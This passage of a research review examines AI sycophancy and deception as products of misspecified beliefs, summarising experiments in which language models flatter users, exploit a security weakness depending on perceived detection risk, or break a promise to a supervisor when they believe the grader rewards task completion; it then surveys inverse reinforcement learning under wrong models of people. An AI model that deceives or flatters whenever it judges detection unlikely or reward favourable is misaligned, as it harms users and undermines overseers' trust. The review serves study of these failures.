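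A little experimenting would not correct the agent's mistake. If it were honest one time in ten, $\theta^*$ would fall only to 0.56. From the same trials, an agent with separate estimates for the two answers would learn that honesty earns more reward.

There are four regimes, depending on whether each probability is above or below one half:

| Approval for flattery and honesty | Agent with the false model | Correctly informed agent |
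|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | Flatters | Flatters |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | Either, depending on its past | Honest |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | Switches back and forth | Honest |

In the last case, an agent that flatters gets approval 20% of the time and infers that honesty would get it 80% of the time. It switches to honesty, gets approval 40% of the time, infers that flattery would get it 60% of the time, and switches back. Like Nyarko's monopolist, it never settles on one action. If it weights all its past observations equally, the share of flattery in its actions converges to a quarter.

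Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination by relabelling the actions. Flattery becomes a fluent but false answer, and honesty becomes a true answer that may sound less confident. The agent assumes that anything in favour of fluency counts against truth.

### When the reward is at fault

The false model makes honesty harder to guarantee. A correctly informed agent is honest whenever $p_H$ exceeds $p_S$, but an agent with the false model is sure to be honest only if $p_H$ is above one half and $p_S$ is below it. Xu and colleagues conclude that designers must make sure flattery fails more often than it succeeds, as well as rewarding honesty more than flattery.

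That conclusion follows from the model, but it covers only cases where honesty is better rewarded. If $p_S$ exceeds $p_H$, a correctly informed agent also flatters, and the fault lies in the reward. According to the paper, human preference data often favour agreement over correctness, so this may well be the more common case.

Correcting the agent's belief could then make its behavior worse. Suppose flattery wins approval 80% of the time and honesty 60%. An agent with the false model that starts out honest will believe that flattery wins approval only 40% of the time, so it will stay honest, whereas a correctly informed agent will flatter.

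### Deception and the risk of detection

In the paper's model of deception, honesty brings a certain payoff $V_H$. Deception brings a larger payoff $V_S$ if it succeeds, and a loss $V_F$ if someone detects it. The agent knows the payoffs but not the probability of detection, $\theta$, and it can only believe values within a fixed range. Deception looks worthwhile if $(1-\theta)V_S + \theta V_F$ is greater than $V_H$, which means that $\theta$ must be below

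$$\frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}.$$

With payoffs of 100 for successful deception, 10 for honesty and −100 for detected deception, the threshold is 90/200, or 0.45. The main theorem assumes that the true risk of detection is above this threshold, which makes honesty the better choice.

Suppose the true risk is 0.7, so that deception loses 40 on average. An overconfident agent that can only believe the risk is between 0 and 0.1 will raise its estimate to 0.1 as evidence accumulates. It then expects deception to gain 80 on average, so it keeps deceiving however often it gets caught. A pessimistic agent that can only believe the risk is above 0.9 never deceives.

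The middle case is an agent whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.6. If it has never tried deception, it has seen no evidence that rules out any value in that range. It stays honest if it believes the risk is near the top of the range, and tries deception if it believes the risk is near the bottom. Honesty is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium, while deception is rationalisable but not an equilibrium. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment".

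The agent's model need not be misspecified here. If the true risk is 0.5, it lies inside the agent's range, and the agent only lacks evidence. The paper acknowledges this and says that the result is the same whether or not the model is misspecified, which is hard to reconcile with its subtitle, *Rational Misalignment Driven by Model Misspecification*.

It is also doubtful that deception would persist in this case. Rationalisability rules out some long-run behaviour, but it doesn't show that all the remaining behaviour will occur. Each attempt at deception gives a Bayesian agent more evidence about the risk. If it kept trying, its estimate of the risk would approach 0.5, which is above the threshold, and it would stop permanently.

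### Experiments on six models

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models from four developers: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. Without training the models, they put a record of recent actions and rewards in the prompt and treated each model's response to that record as its updated belief.

In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a random score of 0 or 1, with probabilities that depended on its choice. The researchers used a 10 × 10 grid of values for $p_S$ and $p_H$. For each pair, they ran 50 steps with ten random seeds, showed the model its ten most recent interactions, and measured its behaviour over the last ten steps. In the prompt, they asked the models to maximise a "User Satisfaction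 Score" and to look at the record to see what earned it, but did not tell them what to believe about approval.

The results broadly matched the four regimes. The models were almost always honest when only honesty earned high rewards, and almost always sycophantic when only sycophancy did. When both earned high rewards, the rate of sycophancy varied widely between runs. When both earned low rewards, the models switched between the two answers most often.

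However, a learner without the false model could behave in much the same way. Suppose an agent estimates the two approval rates separately, remembers ten interactions, and assumes that an answer it has no record of trying would succeed half the time. If flattery has been succeeding 60% of the time, the agent has no reason to try honesty. If flattery has been succeeding only 20% of the time, it tries honesty. If honesty then succeeds only 40% of the time, the agent returns to flattery once it has forgotten flattery's failures. This agent has too little data, but its model is not misspecified. It is also unclear how far the experiment measures sycophancy in the ordinary sense, since a model that agreed because agreement scored well was following its instructions.

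In the deception experiment, the models chose between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it, with the payoffs of 100, 10 and −100. The researchers varied the true risk of detection from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, again with 50 steps, a ten-step record and ten seeds. This time they did set the beliefs, using three system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation):

- The overconfident agent was a hacker who put the risk below 10%.
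- The conflicted agent was to estimate the risk from its record, but never to go below 10% or above 60%.
- The pessimistic agent was a cautious security researcher who put the risk above 90%.

Models with the overconfident prompt exploited the weakness almost every time, even when detection was certain. Those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with the conflicted prompt deceived less as the risk rose, but often continued to some extent above the 0.45 threshold. This may be because the record is short. After ten honest steps, it no longer shows that the model was ever caught, so the model may try again.

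### Whether a prompt installs a belief

The deception experiment supports the theory only if the prompts changed what the models believed. The overconfident prompt also included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that ignored ten detections in a row was following its instructions. The pessimistic prompt stated that safety was the model's highest priority. That describes the model's goals, so the model's good behaviour under this prompt isn't clear evidence about the effect of beliefs.

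*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) studied how models treat false statements that a prompt presents as facts. It counted a model as believing a statement only if the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. In one test, 30% of responses from the small model Qwen3-8B went along with the false statement, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. A readout of the model's internal activations also contained words such as "false" and "wrong" more often when the prompt included a false statement than when it included none.

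After Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about ten thousand other false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt, the belief rate on simple questions about new facts rose from 9% to 86%. They still don't claim that the model believes what a prompt tells it about its own situation, because it might just be going along with the prompt. In the security game, what the prompt says about the risk of detection is a statement of this kind.

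A model has no prior knowledge of an invented security system, so it might accept a stated risk more readily than a claim that New York is the capital of Canada. But Sutradhar and Roger found that their method fell short on events too recent to be in the model's training data, because the model attributed those facts to the prompt.

Researchers can install beliefs more firmly by training a model on synthetic documents that take the belief for granted. Sutradhar and Roger report that *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that this method, unlike prompting, produced beliefs that carried over to new questions and held up when challenged. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on the reactions of a person talking to a counsellor. In other roles, the models kept 44–88% of the original shift in belief. Models that had learned to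 think of themselves as worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own in unrelated tasks.

### A belief about the question

A rival account also attributes sycophancy to a wrong belief, but one about the question rather than about approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models treat a user's assertion as stronger evidence than it is. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right.

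The models followed such claims more often when they came from an apparently credible source than when they came from the user. When a credible source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The models also deferred about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. If they were seeking the user's approval, they should have deferred less when the user couldn't see the answer.

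An agent like the one Xu and colleagues describe might still defer in private if it thought that graders reward agreement too. It is harder to explain why it would side with a textbook over the user. But the rival account also has a limitation, because it covers only factual questions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise of a user's work or validation of their moral views.

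A model that defers too much to users may also learn readily from good sources. In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. For answers from credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%. Shapira and colleagues also disabled 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models, targeting weights that supported sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

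Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging whether a model defers too much to a user. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is 90% sure of one. It should switch to the other answer only if the user is more than nine times as likely to assert that answer when it is true as when it is false. *BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to distinguish sycophancy from a rational response to what the user has said.

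A user can make a related mistake about a sycophantic AI. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a person shares a hypothesis with a chatbot, which replies with examples chosen to fit it. The person treats these examples as independent evidence. If each is twice as likely under the person's hypothesis as under the alternative, five of them turn even odds into 32 to 1, although the chatbot would have supplied them whether or not the hypothesis was true. The person can update perfectly and still go wrong because their model of where the examples come from is misspecified.

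### Learning from a prompt and learning in training

Xu and colleagues use learning within a prompt as a proxy for learning in training, and cite theoretical work that treats learning within a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference. But models can respond differently to the same evidence in a prompt and in training. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that a claim in a prompt had more influence if its source seemed reliable. *Believe It or Not* found that when models learned claims by training on documents, the apparent credibility of the source had little effect.

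Reinforcement learning also needn't work through beliefs about reward. In a basic version of it, the model samples answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. For a choice between two answers, the average update to the log-odds of flattery is proportional to

$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)(p_S - p_H).$$

With approval rates of 0.6 for flattery and 0.8 for honesty, this is negative for any mixture of the two. Training therefore pushes the model towards honesty even if it starts out flattering 90% of the time. The shift is slow if honest answers are rare and doesn't happen if the model never gives an honest answer, but there is no tipping point at 75%. The trap that Xu and colleagues describe requires a model that chooses its answers based on what it believes will earn reward.

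Some models seem to work this way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

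The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about reward therefore had a large effect on behaviour, especially later in training. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting these beliefs in a prompt because the model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

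This is good evidence for one premise of *Epistemic Traps*, that what a model believes about reward can determine whether it is honest. It doesn't show that models acquire false beliefs about reward by themselves and then get stuck with them. Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about what graders reward, but say that further training typically reduces these errors.

Whether models have beliefs stable enough for the theory to apply is a separate question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 1,500 cases, with 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then tried to predict some of a model's responses from the others, using a single number for its degree of belief. For the most capable models,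 the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

These beliefs could still change from one run to the next. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, typically about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case depended on which line of reasoning it produced first. A model that reaches a different belief when it reasons again is less likely to stay in a trap than an agent that keeps the same belief forever.

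The same approach could test the sycophancy theory directly, although none of the three areas concerned reward. After a language model has flattered ten times and won approval six times, a researcher could ask it how often honesty would have won approval. The false model implies an answer of about 40%, while an agent with no evidence about honesty might say 50%. For the best language models, Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

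### Pessimism as a cure

Xu and colleagues define an AI system as safe if none of its rationalisable actions is unsafe. They recommend "subjective model engineering", which means designing an agent that cannot form the beliefs that would justify unsafe behaviour. In the deception model, every belief the agent can hold about the chance of detection should lie above the threshold. They suggest building a separate risk-assessing module that can't output a risk estimate below some minimum, training on more examples of failure and caution, or disabling the internal circuits that represent low risk.

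Pessimism isn't needed when the true risk is above the threshold, because an agent with an accurate belief would be honest anyway. Below the threshold, pessimism can keep the agent honest only by making it believe something false. The proposal therefore corrects one misspecification by introducing another. A model that can't represent low risks would also judge them poorly in legitimate work, such as assessing whether a computer system is secure.

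The protection also depends on the stakes. An agent that puts the risk of detection at 90% will not deceive for a prize of 100, but the perceived risk needed to deter it rises with the prize. If detection is still worth −100 to this agent and honesty is still worth 10, any prize above 1,000 makes deception look worthwhile. Its pessimism does not change its goals, and it would still prefer to deceive if it could avoid detection. An agent that valued successful deception at less than 10 would be honest whatever it believed about the risk.

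## Inferring a person's preferences with a wrong model of the person

An observer who wants to know what a person values usually has only a record of what the person did. Bayesian IRL applies Bayes' rule to that record. For each candidate reward function $R$, the observer uses the behavioural model to work out the policy $\pi_R$ that a person with those preferences would follow, then updates the probability of $R$ according to how likely the person's actions are under $\pi_R$.

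If the person took actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The café observer did this with two candidates, thirst and love of walking, but worked out the policies incorrectly. The usual behavioural model is Boltzmann rationality. Its standard form makes four assumptions, all of which real people break: the person knows how the world works, has the options the observer thinks they have, plans far enough ahead to account for all the rewards, and has nothing left to learn.

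### What the person knew

An observer can misjudge a person's preferences by overestimating what the person knows. Suppose a driver doesn't take a toll road that costs 5 dollars and saves ten minutes. An observer who assumes the driver knows this will conclude that the driver values their time at less than 30 dollars an hour. If the driver thinks the toll road saves only two minutes, the same choice shows only that they value their time at less than 150 dollars an hour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that a learned reward function can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

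Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may wrongly believe the drug works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Similarly, if someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, an IRL algorithm could wrongly infer that they enjoy resetting passwords.

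A person may also know more than the observer. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The hospital's records leave out blood pressure. An observer using Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ would infer that B is better than A by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, for every patient, and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. An assistant built on this inference would give everyone B, which is the wrong treatment for the patients with low blood pressure.

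Economists usually interpret such variation in the doctors' favour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the models economists use to infer preferences from repeated choices. Both fields arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities. But in the economists' version, the person always picks the best action, and the choices look random only because the person sees something the observer doesn't. The two interpretations predict the same behaviour but differ on whether a quarter of the patients got the wrong treatment.

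Benac and colleagues propose a way to measure how much information might be missing. Their algorithm first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded decisions. It then holds that function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the remaining decisions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the doctors were responding to something outside the records, although the method can't identify what it was. In tests, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information, but hiding unimportant information had little effect. The method assumes that the doctors are experts, so if some of them chose badly, it would attribute their errors to missing data.

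### Which options the person had

An observer who wrongly thinks that a person could have done something may infer that the person wanted to avoid it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, bigger bag on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

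This error can grow quickly. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the shopper is equally likely to prefer the cheap bag by 1 or the flashy bag by 1. With $\beta = 1$, it expects a shopper who prefers the cheap bag to buy the flashy one 27% of the time, and a shopper who prefers the flashy bag to buy it 73% of the time. After four purchases of the flashy bag, the robot is 98% sure that the shopper prefers it. If the robot had known that the shopper only ever noticed the flashy bag, it would have stayed at 50%, because someone who notices only one option will choose it whatever they prefer.

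Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids, each 20 squares by 20, containing lava and a goal. The true reward function penalised lava and time and gave a reward of 2 for reaching the goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from their own list of options, and a robot inferred the reward function while assuming the person had chosen from a different list. Regret, in the table below, is how much worse the robot's route was, under the true reward function, than the route it would have taken if it had known the right list. Each row averages 24 cases.

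| Error in the robot's list | Person had the best option on either list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some options added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not make the robot's route worse. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In the paper's example of such a case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the slightly less bad one. The robot's list included this route, but every other route on the list was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot therefore inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when the person actually wanted a short route that avoided it.

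The first two rows cancel out exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the person would make the same choice from either list, and the robot is as likely to have list X while the person has list Y as the other way round. If one arrangement does harm, the reverse does an equal amount of good, so expected regret is zero. This is only an average, so a particular error can still do harm.

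The paper suggests that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, since the disasters require some real options to be missing from its list. That seems sensible but isn't safe, because the robot in the supermarket had assumed too many options. So had the robot in another of the paper's experiments, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, assumed the person had rejected it, and ended up with a regret of 0.67.

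It can even be unclear what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind, which video doesn't show. An algorithm that sorts video into actions before inferring preferences has to assume an answer to such questions, and it can't learn the answer from its data.

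### How far ahead the person plans

In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a utility of −1, and finishing brings a reward $R$ that shrinks very slightly with each day's delay. Alice does the task on the last day, whereas a fully rational person would do it on the first day if $R$ were above 1, and otherwise never.

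Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience, explains how someone can care about a task and still put it off. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$. The effort of working has a value of $-1$ to her, and the reward, worth 2.5, arrives the day after she works. Working today is then worth $2.5/2 - 1 = 0.25$ to her, and working tomorrow is worth $2.5/3 - 1/2 = 0.33$, so she decides to work tomorrow. The next day she makes the same comparison and puts the work off again. On the last day, she would lose the reward by waiting, so she works.

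Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two Bayesian observers. One assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise, while the other allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter. After she had waited six days, the first observer was very confident that she did not care enough about the task to do it. When she finally did it, this observer attributed her choices over all nine days to noise, and its estimate of $R$ returned to roughly where it had started. The second observer never became confident that she didn't care enough.

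The claim that Alice doesn't care about the task predicts her behaviour correctly on eight days out of nine. In a more extreme example from the same essay, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work will be right 99% of the time. An observer who understands the plan could be right every time, but two wrong predictions about its details would make them less accurate than the first observer. Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis predicts actions best, so it can favour a completely wrong account of the person over a mostly correct one with a small flaw, and the longer the plan, the smaller the flaw needed for this to happen.

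Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that a correct understanding would also improve predictions of the details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam, but they point out that such expectations have failed before. When they wrote in 2017, language models that incorporated the tree structure of grammar had predicted text less well than models without it.

They also worry about the kind of data available. Internet companies have short records of many people, and it is hard to tell from these whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. Longer records have systematic gaps. A student's browsing history may show months of reading course notes without showing the exam or the job that followed.

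Models of limited foresight have since improved predictions of real behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. Their model learns one reward function and several policies that look different distances ahead, then learns how to mix these policies in each situation. On new episodes, it predicted 65% of actions in the crossing game, compared with 55% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the highway game, the figures were 72% and 63%.

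As the 99-day example shows, a model can predict behavior better without estimating preferences better. Kim and colleagues inferred a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method, so the improvement in prediction seems to have come mostly from the model of planning. The inferred planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which is some evidence that it measures something real.

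For some purposes, a model of a person only needs to predict what they do. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published use of IRL, in which Google researchers learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. According to Kim and colleagues, the researchers found that looking ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as looking ahead without limit. Mistakes about why people choose their routes matter least in a case like this, because a route planner uses the learned preferences in much the same setting they were learned in.

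### Whether the person is still learning

People who are still finding out what they like don't yet act on their real preferences. Someone who tries five thrillers and five documentaries before settling on thrillers will look, after those ten films, like someone with no preference between the two genres. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, the learner finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

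What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. If the person has "no regret", meaning that their average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can find the person's favourite option by assuming at every step that the person's last choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the person's.

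But the observer can't work out how much the learner likes anything else. A viewer who watches nothing but thrillers may dislike all other films or may like every genre equally, and has no regret in either case. No method of inference can tell these cases apart, however long the observer watches. This matters if the thrillers run out and an assistant has to recommend something else.

An observer can infer much more from a learner whose choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern, because the less preferred choices are also informative. If $\beta = 1$ and a viewer's films are 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries, the observer can infer that the viewer values thrillers over comedies by $\ln 3.5$ (about 1.25) and comedies over documentaries by $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). The viewer's early experiments distort these shares less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the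 observer's average error shrinks to zero if the learner's own estimates approach the truth quickly enough.

That condition rules out learners with misspecified models of the world. Even after the seller with the wrong demand curve has finished learning, an observer would still attribute the effect of the seller's false belief to a cost.

### What it costs to assume the wrong bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrong assumptions about a person's irrationality harm the inference of their preferences far more than the irrationality itself does. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the inference couldn't be checked. Each simulated person planned using a distorted version of the standard equation for optimal behaviour. Some were short-sighted, for example, while others were too optimistic, overestimated their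 control over events or weighed losses more heavily than gains.

The main test used 20 small random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A Bayesian observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour, and its score was the final probability it gave to the true reward function. Observers that knew the person's bias generally did well, but those that assumed Boltzmann rationality often did very badly, sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their prior.

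Evidence can leave an observer worse off than having none if it makes the observer confident of something false. In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the distant one.

An observer who understands a person's bias can learn more about their preferences than if the person were rational. Every type of bias except the one about gains and losses had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. This happens because rational people with different preferences often do the same thing. Someone who always makes the best choice will pick tea over coffee every time, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly. A Boltzmann-rational person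 with $\beta = 1$ will pick tea 73% of the time if they prefer it by 1 and 88% of the time if they prefer it by 2, so the observer can infer the strength of the preference from how often they pick each drink.

A driving simulation produced the same effect. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, so the observer could gain at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, nats of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic the same way under all four, and the observer gained 0.004 nats. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. The observer gained 0.70 nats from this driver, about as much as from ruling out half of the possibilities.

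In many cases, the observer inferred preferences better by knowing the type of bias, but not its strength, than by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Treating one form of short-sightedness as another also worked better than ignoring short-sightedness. These results are encouraging, but each simulated person had a single bias from a known list, while real people have several at once, including some that nobody has described. Mathematical results on how far a small error of this kind can throw off the inferred preferences are less encouraging.

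### Many explanations for the same behaviour

An algorithm that learned people's biases from their behaviour, along with their preferences, would not need a full list of biases in advance, which may be impossible to write. Armstrong and Mindermann show that data alone is not enough to do this, because the observer sees only the combined result of a reward function and the planner that turns it into actions.

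Take someone who walks to a café on dry days and stays at home on wet ones. That is their whole policy, and the observer knows it perfectly. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for going (dry, wet) | Reward for staying (dry, wet) | Planner | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | Counts rain as 3 worse than it is, then picks the higher reward | Encourage the person to go out on wet days |
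| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the higher reward | Support what the person already does |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Picks the lower reward | Get the person to do the opposite |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Goes if dry and stays if wet, whatever the reward | Nothing, since nothing matters to the person |

More observation can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict the same action in every possible situation. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and simply produces that behaviour.

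An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Suppose one reward function has the widest gap between its best and worst possible outcomes. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under that function plus its loss under the exact opposite function equals that gap. Its loss under at least one of the two is therefore at least half the largest loss possible. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

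Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three parts:

1. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for any explanation can be turned into a program for the behaviour with very little extra code. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
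2. Given a program for the behaviour, the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations each take only a few more lines. All three are thus among the simplest explanations possible.
3. A sensible explanation has to include how large each bias is and when it applies. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Details like these make the explanation longer.

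The paper acknowledges that the third part is an argument, not a proof. Even if the argument fails, simplicity can't rule out the mirror image of a sensible explanation, which is only a couple of minus signs longer.

Redefining simplicity does not easily avoid this conclusion. Someone could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is very short, but only if they already knew that explanation. Taking running time into account makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme explanations but still allow hybrids, such as a person who is indifferent in some situations and rational in others.

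An observer can still learn what a person wants by assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, which excludes the absurd anti-rational and indifferent explanations. It is harder to choose between the first two rows of the table, in which the person either overestimates how unpleasant the rain will be or just likes being at home when it rains. People who know all the facts may disagree about which is true, and an assistant that chooses wrongly will either nag someone about a harmless taste or leave them with a bias it could have helped correct.

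### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for what an observer has to add, such as beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share many of these assumptions. But the paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If an AI system learned its normative assumptions from people, they would therefore depend on which people it learned from.

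If we could look inside a person, we might find evidence about their preferences that their behaviour doesn't provide. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand. Bob has been betting as though he holds that pair, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will win. Both explanations fit the call, though their reward functions are exact opposites.

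If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would first have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and finding what represents it in a human brain is much harder. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards seems easier, but it settles the matter only if the observer assumes that she is trying to get what she wants and that her aims are the same in both games.

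*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a few weak assumptions of this kind are enough to learn the planner from data. Simulated people moved around grids with seven rewarded squares. The twelve types of people included hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and people who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. A neural network learned how these people turned rewards into actions.

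All versions of the method assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid. One version was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. It learned a model of the person's planning from those and used it to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. Another version was given no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal, and it started with a network already trained to plan well. The measure of success was the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

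Averaged over the twelve types, the version with some known rewards achieved 90% and the version that started from near-optimality achieved 86%. The same kind of network achieved 80% if it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67% if it assumed perfect rationality, so learning the biases helped. But the network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its performance. With a perfectly rational person, the version with some known rewards achieved 87%, while an exact calculation that assumed rationality achieved 98%.

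Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is small compared with this loss, but their detailed results suggest a more mixed picture. The exact calculation did better than the learned planner for all six types of people who acted without random noise, even the biased ones. For people who were rational apart from Boltzmann noise, however, the exact calculation made the wrong assumption about noise and achieved only 9%. The learned planner, which was less exact but could adapt, achieved 91%.

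The experiment also gives a striking example of good predictions with wrong preferences. These are the results for perfectly rational people, with accuracy measured on new grids:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Available reward achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes rationality | 26% | 98% |
| Learned planner that starts near-optimal | 64% | 89% |
| Learned planner with no such start | 72% | 3% |

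The order is completely reversed. Several moves are often equally good, so a low prediction score is less bad than it looks. Even so, the method that best predicted behaviour learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Without an assumption that people are roughly rational, the network could encode their behaviour in the planner and leave the reward function nearly meaningless, much like the indifferent explanation of the café-goer.

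The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different areas. For example, someone may be patient with money but impulsive with food, and using a planner learned from their savings decisions would then lead to wrong inferences about their food preferences.

A wrong explanation is more dangerous if the observer can also influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that the buyers really like the products. A system that gives even a small probability to this conclusion may have a reason to manipulate people if the new "preferences" are much easier to satisfy than the old ones. Their framework can describe this manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly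 by their own standards, but only after the observer has determined what those standards are.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

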